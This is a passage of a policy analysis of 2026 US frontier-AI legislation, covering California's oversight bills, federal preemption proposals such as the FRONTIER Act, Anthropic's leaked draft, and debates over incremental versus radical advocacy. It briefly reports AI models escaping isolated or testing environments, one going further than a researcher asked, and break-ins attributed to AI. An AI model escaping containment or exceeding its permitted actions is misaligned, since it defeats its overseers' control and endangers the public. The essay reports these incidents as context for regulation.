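The office might get much wider powers. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes it as able to restrict frontier research, delay the internal use of new models and make companies use part of their computing power to reduce risks. In this account the powers depend on official findings that AI is advancing dangerously fast, so who makes those findings and how quickly would matter a lot.

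Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a temporary moratorium on developing self-improving AI. Another of his measures would require continuous human oversight of AI development, using evaluators set up under an earlier law, presumably his own SB 813. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package also includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. SB 1047 also had a shutdown requirement, but SB 53 did not.

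The Assure Act would place outside auditors in major AI companies. AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says it would also let state officials halt a model's training in an emergency. SB 1047 had no provision for an official to do this without going to court.

None of these bills is law. California's constitution normally makes committees wait 30 days before they act on a new bill, and by then the state will have a new governor. Becker's and McNerney's bills appear to create new laws rather than amend SB 53, and Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* presents his as the first of its kind. The Assure Act is closer to an extension of SB 53. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors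 in major AI companies*, reports that it would expand the state's AI regulations to more companies and to the development of models, a stage that OpenAI had asked SB 53 to cover.

The new bills would use parts of the existing laws. Becker's bill, for example, relies on the emergency agency that receives SB 53's incident reports. Its sponsors include Encode and the Secure AI Project, which also sponsored SB 53. These groups would not have returned a year later with a much stronger proposal if they had thought SB 53 was enough.

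### Earlier laws, incidents and rising capability

The earlier laws could explain these stricter measures. So could the break-ins of 2026 and the rapid improvement of AI, though these two explain some developments better than others.

| Development | Earlier laws | Incidents | Rising capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's law, December 2025 | Uses definitions close to SB 53's | Too early for the 2026 break-ins | Possible background cause |
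| Illinois's audits, July 2026 | Share SB 53's core duties | Signed ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Plausible, since Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials that spring |
| OpenAI's request, August 2026 | SB 53 gave it a law to amend | Probably the main cause | Made the break-in possible |
| California's bills, December 2026 | Use SB 53's agency and SB 813's evaluators | One of Bonta's stated reasons | Explains the focus on self-improvement |

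Illinois is the best case for the ratchet claim because its legislators acted before the summer's most prominent incident, but AI models' hacking ability was already a concern. In April, an early version of Mythos broke out of an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to, then went further than the researcher had asked.

The December bills are harder to attribute to SB 53. Bonta said he supported Becker's bill to address the problems behind his lawsuit against OpenAI. But the break-ins alone would more likely have led to rules on testing and cybersecurity than to a cap on self-improvement. Companies' growing use of AI to train new models seems a better explanation for the cap. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who spoke in support of the bill, said this cycle was accelerating both the technology and its dangers.

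Congress provides a rough comparison because it had no general law on frontier AI to build on, yet similar proposals appeared there. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* announced Rep. George Whitesides' plan to monitor self-improving AI and cited the break-in from the month before. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna planned in September to go further and ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards existed. Khanna had opposed SB 1047 and told Mission Local he did not regret it, because he thought regulation belonged at the federal level.

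Khanna and Whitesides both represent California, so the state's debate may have influenced them. Still, these proposals suggest that demand for strong controls would have risen in 2026 even without SB 53. The state law added an agency, definitions and a coalition that already knew how to get a bill through the legislature.

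## Federal bills that would override state AI laws

With one clause, Congress could cancel much of what California, New York and Illinois have done to regulate AI. Courts would enforce a federal limit on how strict state laws can be, so a state could not pass a stronger law however alarmed its voters were. Complacency, by contrast, holds back stronger laws through public opinion.

### One state duty under a floor and under a ceiling

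New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. If Congress replaced that deadline with a 15-day one like California's, a developer whose model escaped its control would have 12 more days to report it.

| | Federal floor | Federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Report to New York | Due by March 4 | No longer required |
| Report to the federal government | Due by March 16 | Due by March 16 |
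| New York later wants reports within 24 hours | It amends its own law | It has to persuade Congress |
| The federal agency stops enforcing its rule | New York still enforces its own | Nobody enforces a deadline, unless Congress let the states enforce the federal one |

New York loses twelve days' warning under the ceiling in this case, but losing the power to change the rule later matters more. A ceiling can also remove a duty without replacing it. If Congress barred states from requiring audits of AI developers and required none itself, Illinois's annual audits would end.

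A ceiling can lower p1, the earlier formula's term for the chance of strong controls once the modest rule exists. Suppose that over five years Congress has a 10% chance of passing a strong control and the states together have a 30% chance, independently of each other. The chance of at least one is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 37%. A floor doesn't change that figure, but a ceiling that covers strong controls cuts it to 10%, unless the new law also makes Congress more willing to act again. With V at 40, the loss is 0.27 × 40 = 10.8, so the federal law would need a direct benefit above 10.8 to be worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and the calculation overstates the loss somewhat because it values a strong law in one state as highly as a national one.

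### The moratorium of 2025 and the December order

The first serious federal attempt to override state AI laws included no federal rules to replace them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators tied the ban to federal broadband money, and Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for areas such as child safety. Blackburn then withdrew her support and moved to strike the provision. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself joined the majority once the provision was certain to fail.

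Technology companies wanted preemption before any state had enacted a modest frontier law like SB 53. They were reacting to state AI legislation in general. According to Built In, which cites the National Conference of State Legislatures, 38 states adopted more than 100 AI laws in the first half of 2025.

House leaders failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill that December, and on December 11 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot void a state law by order, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws, threatened to withhold broadband funds from some states, and asked his advisers to draft a uniform federal law for Congress. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Pritzker signed Illinois's law the following July.

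By March 2026 Blackburn, who had blocked the moratorium, had her own preemption bill. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that it would override at least some state AI laws. Unlike the moratorium, it offered a safeguard in exchange, which her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes as a duty of care on developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users.

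Later proposals also paired an override of state laws with federal duties for frontier developers, until November, when a group of House members proposed federal duties without an override.

| Proposal in 2026 | Main federal power | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft, June | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Bars state laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Permanently bars state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
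| Senate draft, September | Government can block the release of unsafe models | Overrides state laws, to an extent still unpublished |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Commerce Department can ask a court to block a model | Bars similar state duties, and stops states from suspending models |
| SAFE AI Act, outline, November | Emergency power to stop dangerous models | Lets states set stricter rules |

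### The draft with a three-year bar

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act for comment on June 4. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page text that would require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks for catastrophic risks. The draft defines these risks using the casualty and damage figures in California's law. The sponsors built on a state law, as the ratchet claim predicts, but their draft would also preempt that law for three years.

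The Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from applying laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but they could still have regulated how people use one. Trahan's office said that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call points out that the bill does not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also says the clause could displace all three.

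ARI president Brad Carson said the bill would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling, and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

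DLA Piper reports that the draft also included a long-standing proposal to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in statute. The center has lacked one since 2023, when it was the AI Safety Institute. With a statutory basis, a later president could not have abolished it by order.

A three-year bar on state AI laws is a mild ceiling because it would expire unless Congress renewed it. But anyone who expects the decisive events in AI to happen before 2030 would see little difference between that and a permanent bar.

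### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

Seven weeks after the draft, its sponsors introduced the part on frontier developers as a separate bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists three Republicans and three Democrats backing the bill. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* called seven weeks fast for Congress on any subject.

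The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developers. Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Companies with over $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate. A company that spent billions on training but had almost no revenue would stay in the lowest tier.

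This bill is tougher in several respects than the state laws it would replace. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, whereas SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. A loss of control would be a reportable incident, and the summary mentions no requirement that anyone be hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the states mostly let companies design for themselves.

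The bill contains a strong control as well. The full text, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out how it would work:

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The Secretary suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order.
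3. A final order, with written reasons, lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.
4. The company can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

An order would normally also cover new models that a company trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so the company could not get around the order by training an imitation.

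The July bill's clause on state laws covers less than June's, but it never expires. It would bar states from imposing duties on developers related to disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The summary refers to "new" duties, but it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, so those laws would probably lose most of their force too. A state cap on computing power does not clearly fall into any of these categories, so the bill might displace California's modest law and still leave room for a strong one, though courts would have to settle that. States would also still control their own purchasing, so a state could perhaps refuse to buy AI from a company that rejected outside audits.

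The narrower clause changed some minds. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, also had concerns about the draft. Purser called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still objected that state laws would stop applying immediately, while the market for verification would take years to set up. The bill's deadlines support this. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would not need to hire a verifier until a year after the first suitable one got its license. That makes at least eighteen months, and the verifier could then take up to six more months to deliver its first report. ARI also complained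 that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. This is true of ordinary releases, which would not need advance approval, but it leaves out the Secretary's emergency power.

The bill would also make some later tightening difficult. The summary describes a power for the Under Secretary to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but none to lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models. Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits after a catastrophe except in cases of willful misconduct, so the licensing office would be mainly responsible for keeping them careful.

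### The Senate negotiations

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would create a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A company could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text, and they had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

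Senators John Thune, the majority leader, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Cruz led the talks. In 2025 Cruz had championed a ban on state AI laws with no federal safety duties attached. Fourteen months later he was negotiating a bill that combined an override of state laws with a power close to the one Newsom had vetoed in SB 1047. This change of position is better evidence than a speech by a longtime supporter of regulation, but aides, a lobbyist and another unnamed source described the terms, so Cruz may not have accepted all of them. He said publicly that he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Those concerns and the summer's break-ins could explain the change even if state laws had no influence on it.

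### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the bill's narrow conditions for blocking a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, reach California's thresholds for casualties or damage, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model.

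Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. Commerce would presumably describe that harm in its petition, since it would have to prove the risk, but the court would still start with a list of reasons to refuse the order.

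SB 1047 also relied on a court, so needing a judge does not by itself make a control weak. It matters more whether the model stays in use during the dispute. The FRONTIER Act suspends the model during that time, while Anthropic's draft would presumably leave it in use until the court ruled. Because the risk is by definition imminent, a delay of a few weeks could make the power useless.

The independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would also work for the companies they check, but they would need a license and would risk losing it.

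Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports but leave child-safety laws in place. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, a strong control that the FRONTIER Act may still allow. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Stronger rules could then come only from Congress. Purser said that a law that overrides many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

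Hashim concluded that the bill could forestall stronger regulation at a time when Congress seemed unusually open to it. He is right about the law, because the draft would bar both the states and the agency from regulating. It is harder to say whether Congress would also lose interest. A disaster could quickly revive that interest, but people would be harmed first, as they were in the poisonings before the 1938 drug law.

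Parts of the draft were better than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security and ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic also had reason to want a judge between itself and the administration, since the Commerce Department had forced two of its models offline in June. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz, who thought the company feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. The FRONTIER Act addresses the same fear with expiry dates, written reasons, a hearing and reports to Congress. It also makes its emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, can restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

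After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. Cimino was treating the override of state law as partly a drafting problem and postponing the argument about courts and evaluators. Earlier in the year, Amodei had called for the government to be able to block unsafe models, but the leaked draft provided a much weaker version of that power.

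### The case for one national standard

A frontier model is the same product in every state. If California capped the computing power that companies could spend on self-improving AI, people in Ohio would live with the result without having voted for anyone who decided it. The federal government also has classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that no state agency can match. Companies also want to know what the law requires. Rep. Scott Franklin, the Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a release from his office that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road".

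National rules need not depend on one enforcer. In answers about the June draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said that state attorneys general could receive companies' nonpublic reports and share enforcement with the federal attorney general, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". This would help if a federal agency stopped enforcing a ceiling, but it would not let states set a stricter standard. The office compares the arrangement to the Clean Air Act, but that law lets California seek a waiver to set stricter limits for cars, and the drafts include no similar option for states.

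The usual complaint about a patchwork of state laws is also a weak argument for the FRONTIER Act. Most state AI laws concern uses such as hiring or deepfakes, and the bill would leave rules on uses in place. It would mainly displace three laws that apply to a few very large companies and already share most of their definitions. The burden of complying with all three is probably small. The argument for uniformity is mostly about laws that do not exist yet, since the burden would grow if states passed caps, waiting periods and shutdown rules that differed from one another.

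The timing of an override matters as much as its scope. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. If Congress cancelled state audits immediately but federal audits had to wait for new research, no audits would be required in the meantime. Congress could avoid this gap by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal equivalent takes effect.

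### The turn toward a floor

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" that lets states adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

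Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act the same day, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Congress was weighing minimum federal standards and that the technology industry had lost fights over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut. If Trahan's final text lets stricter state laws stand, as the SAFE AI Act would, it will reverse the clause that ARI opposed most in July.

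The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith, Klaassen and Klonick (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think the election result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. None of the federal bills had become law by early December. Any that Congress does not pass before the new session starts will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

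A new majority in Congress would still need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to pass a law. Trump has asked Congress for preemption and promised not to support guardrails, so a federal minimum that left stricter state laws in place would impose guardrails he opposes without the preemption he asked for. The most obvious bargain is the July bill's, in which Democrats get federal safety duties and Trump gets an override of state laws. Whether supporters of strong controls should accept it depends on how much state power they would have to give up.

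### State laws, incidents and the industry's interest

State laws influenced what Congress wrote. The June draft used California's definition of a catastrophe, the July bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, and both required the audits that Illinois had just adopted. CSIS found that the most ambitious state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law and could serve as the blueprint for a federal law that overrides state laws. The same modest laws could therefore lead to stricter rules, as the ratchet claim predicts, while also limiting how strict later rules can be, as its critics fear.

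It is harder to show that state laws made Congress act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the June draft came after both the Illinois bill's passage and Trump's order on testing advanced models. Anthropic's Mythos had also alarmed officials that spring. LawAI thought the government's treatment of Fable in June showed why the country needed a proper legal process. In a July release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, one supporter cited a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Jacobs cited similar break-ins as a reason for the SAFE AI Act. The state laws explain the contents of these bills well, but the incidents better explain their urgency and emergency powers.

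The industry wanted preemption before any of the three state laws existed, but those laws seem to have changed what companies would accept in return. In 2025, when no state regulated frontier developers in this way, a company could hope for preemption without any federal rule. By 2026, state duties were in force or on the way, so a modest national law that replaced them could leave a company better off, especially if it also prevented stricter ones. Anthropic's draft fits this account, although the company had supported SB 53 and had its own quarrel with the administration.

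State laws therefore probably both gave Congress a model to copy and gave companies a reason to seek a weaker federal law. So far, supporters of an override have mostly offered more in exchange for it over time. They offered no safety duties in 2025, disclosure and audits in June 2026, and a power to suspend models in July. The 99–1 vote had shown that an override with nothing in exchange would fail, and each new incident made a weak offer harder to defend.

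The effect of a federal law on California's December bills would depend heavily on the wording Congress chooses. A law that only set minimum standards would leave them intact. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably cancel their requirements for monthly reports and outside auditors but might leave a cap on computing power in place. Anthropic's leaked draft would also prevent state officials from halting a model in an emergency.

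## Small steps, radical demands and the Overton window

By late 2026, legislators in Sacramento and Washington were proposing to cap computing power and suspend dangerous models. People who wanted such controls had long disagreed about how to make them politically possible. In 2024 Trevor Levin, an advocate of AI safety policy, argued on an online forum for small steps, and several people with experience of Washington replied.

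### The 2024 exchange about small wins

Levin thought advocates relied too much on the image of the Overton window. The image makes it easy to forget that a radical proposal can backfire, because trying to open a real window never closes it. Officials have little time and judge proposals quickly by credibility and consensus. If they hear an extreme idea from one AI safety group, they may dismiss milder ideas from the others.

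He argued that a small win is good in itself, is hard to reverse and leaves less to ask for next time. His model was the agriculture lobby, which quietly makes friends with everybody and collects more than $10 billion in subsidies a year. He admitted he knew of little systematic evidence for either strategy and thought an ideal movement might use both.

One commenter, who had worked in Washington for a long time, replied that Congress no longer rewards small requests. It passes fewer bills than at any time in the modern period, and the ones it passes are large. Some transform a whole field, as Obamacare did. Others are bills Congress has to pass, such as the reauthorization of the Federal Aviation Administration, and members add many small proposals to them. The first kind is evidence against Levin's view, but the second can carry the small proposals he had in mind. In 2025, opponents of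 state regulation tried to attach preemption to the budget and defense bills in the same way.

Another commenter had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings, and none of them mentioned radical ideas. The closest complaint was about visitors who didn't understand why something couldn't happen, such as when a committee had to approve it first. The commenter concluded that advocates do more harm by being uninformed, rude or vague about what they want than by proposing radical ideas. Many officials were curious about the most speculative dangers. This evidence is useful but limited, because these officials had agreed to a meeting, and an official who finds an idea absurd may not invite its supporters back.

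Levin answered that a more radical idea needs a better explanation and usually a more complicated procedure. He thought amending export control law was simple, whereas a new agency to license training runs was outside the Overton window and hard to set up. Events partly supported him in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used existing export law to force two Anthropic models offline and no licensing agency existed.

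The same commenter argued that bold public warnings had moved opinion, citing the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause. Levin agreed about the statement and Hinton, but pointed out that both had warned of a danger without demanding a radical policy. He was unsure whether the pause letter had helped.

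Levin was more critical of Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which argued that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centers by airstrike. He regularly heard people cite "bombing datacenters" as an extreme idea. Sometimes this seemed to make a milder policy look reasonable, but often people took it as proof that AI safety advocates were crazy or did not understand politics.

### Short deadlines and the reporting office

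Levin conceded that small wins are the wrong strategy if very little time remains. If only about three years were left, he would prefer "a 2% shot" at a policy that might work. But if there were five, he thought advocates would be better placed by 2029 if they had won something small in 2024 and again in 2026.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a series of small wins would have a 10% chance of producing the strong policy by 2029. Small wins would then be a better bet than his 2% if there were more than a one-in-five chance that 2029 is soon enough, because 20% of 10% is 2%. On those numbers, someone could expect a short deadline and still reasonably prefer small steps.

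Levin's best example of a small win was the reporting rule in Biden's 2023 executive order. It gave a government office the legal authority to collect information about frontier models. Later officials could expand that office and its authority instead of creating them. By then, many people in government would know how to use the information, and it would seem natural for the government to have it.

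The authority lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked the order. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which had proposed a permanent reporting rule, survived because it also runs export controls. In January 2025 the bureau had issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes it as the first rule to restrict exports of model weights, and notes that it used a computing threshold, as the 2023 order had. Officials had therefore begun to move from requiring reports to restricting exports, roughly as Levin expected. But in May 2025 the new administration announced that it would rescind that rule too.

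Levin claimed that small wins are hard to reverse, but this one wasn't, mainly because it depended on the president. The bureau's experience may have helped the government act against Anthropic's models in 2026, but nobody has shown that it did.

### What extreme demands do to moderate groups

Social scientists call the most extreme part of a movement its *radical flank* and have tested whether it helps or hurts the moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes two online experiments with 2,772 participants. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that wanted either to improve factory farms or to end all human consumption of animals. The group either held peaceful marches or used tactics such as dousing delivery trucks with blood and entrails. Everyone then read the same description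 of a second, moderate group and rated it.

The moderate group gained support when the first group used radical tactics. In a second experiment, on the climate movement, radical tactics also raised support for the moderates, from about 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Participants saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. In the animal rights experiment, however, a radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderates.

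This result gives little support to either side of the 2024 exchange. A ban on superintelligence is a radical demand, but its supporters mostly use peaceful methods, so the experiment gives little reason to think that their demand makes licensing look moderate. Nor does it support Levin's fear that extreme demands discredit everyone else in the movement. The main effect of a radical agenda was on the group that held it. Its support fell by almost two points, about eight times as much as the moderates gained from radical tactics.

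Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favor a contrast between the groups, because participants read about them back to back. A legislator might hear an extreme proposal months before a moderate one and remember only that AI safety people seemed extreme.

Other studies of protest give mixed results:

- *The Radical Flank* reports two experiments in which people read invented newspaper articles. A violent minority increased support for the moderates in a British campaign about university catering. In an American campaign against fracking, it reduced support for the radicals.
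- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which extreme tactics made people less supportive of the cause itself. It counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, so words alone may do some harm.
- Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* describes surveys of the same British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, spent a week blocking a motorway. Support for more moderate climate organizations rose, though there were also signs of polarization.

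Social Change Lab suspects the effect works best in large movements whose factions are easy to tell apart. AI safety is a small movement, and most voters probably could not tell a group that wants audits from one that wants a pause. Extreme demands may not motivate the public much either. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the same lab asked 3,467 British adults in a March 2026 trial how willing they were to act on different harms from AI. Human extinction motivated them least, scoring 14 out of 100.

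These studies all measured the public's reactions, but Levin was mainly worried about officials. An official deciding which groups to meet may react differently from a survey participant.

### What mainstream figures would discuss

The range of AI controls that politicians and company leaders discussed narrowed before it widened, which doesn't fit the idea that modest measures steadily widen the Overton window. If they did, we would expect both groups to have discussed stronger controls in 2025 than in 2023, because more of these measures were in force by then.

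| Period | Strong controls under discussion | The main argument |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Licensing of frontier developers and a six-month pause | Whether to license, and whether a pause was possible |
| 2025 | Bans on risky releases in a few state bills | Whether states should regulate AI at all |
| Late 2026 | Federal power to block models, waits between models, caps on computing power and a ban on superintelligence | How far to slow AI down, and who should decide |

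In May 2023 even the head of a leading developer, Sam Altman of OpenAI, proposed licensing to a Senate subcommittee. Its chair, Blumenthal, put licensing first on his list in July. The pause letter was more controversial. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of experts who signed it, calls the public reaction "explosive" and describes a mainstream debate about whether a pause was desirable or even possible. No government adopted a pause, but respectable people could argue about whether to have one.

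By May 2025 Altman was telling another Senate committee that companies should not need government approval to release their models. That month the House voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws. Leicht observed in the 2025 essay *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that Democrats were hardly resisting the change. They had barely responded to Vance's speech in Paris and had made little effort to protect the AI Safety Institute or Biden's orders.

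Leicht gives two reasons for the narrowing. First, politicians in 2023 knew they did not understand AI, so they welcomed experts, many of whom were worried about safety, but by 2025 politicians thought they understood it. Second, they had come to see safety policy as a Biden-era attempt to regulate technology, and they could easily look up which side an expert had taken over SB 1047. On this account, earlier measures helped to narrow the window by provoking backlash rather than complacency, since Vance and the House majority argued that rules got in the way.

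Leicht also warned advocates against "poisoned" wins, such as state bills that opponents could use against them later. He doubted that state laws could change how leading developers behaved. SB 53 and its successors have not done as much damage as he feared, since the debate moved toward stronger controls in 2026 anyway. But the summer's break-ins may have outweighed whatever harm the state bills did.

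When the debate reopened in 2026, even a weaker measure than the one Trump had revoked looked drastic. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, presented the June order on testing as a major change of policy, although the order was only voluntary (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

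Two weeks later, campaigners for a pause were celebrating. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore recalled that AI safety experts in Berkeley had told her three years earlier that a pause was all but impossible. As signs of change, she pointed to the action against Anthropic's Fable and to the former presidential candidate Mitt Romney, who had called extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". She also cited David Sacks, who had shared an article arguing that companies should stop at once if their leaders' warnings were true. That is weak evidence that Sacks had changed his mind, because he may have meant to mock the warnings.

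### The ban, the letter and the waiting period

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most far-reaching proposal on September 3, 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

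The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That wording could cover models already in use, so a court might read the permanent ban much more widely than the bill's title suggests. The definition also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) found it unclear how much support the bill would get, but thought the proposal showed that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive policy. Discussion of a ban by two left-wing legislators does not make the idea mainstream. Still, Axios noted that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a prominent figure on the populist right, already shared an opposition to data centers.

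The companies' own employees asked for much less. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down later, which is easier to endorse than a demand to slow down now, though ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) made the request sound more immediate. Still, the signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. The 2023 pause letter had no comparable support inside the leading companies.

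Amodei (2026) went further in September, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His plan had three steps: evaluators embedded in companies, coordination among democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reported that Altman and Elon Musk had responded favorably. Karpf questioned whether the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

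In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would bind every frontier developer. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists its elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.
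3. Embedded evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps by making companies wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one.
5. A further rule would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

This was much stronger than the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October. Amodei now wanted a federal law to be "primarily" a floor, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Criticism of the leaked draft may have contributed to the change.

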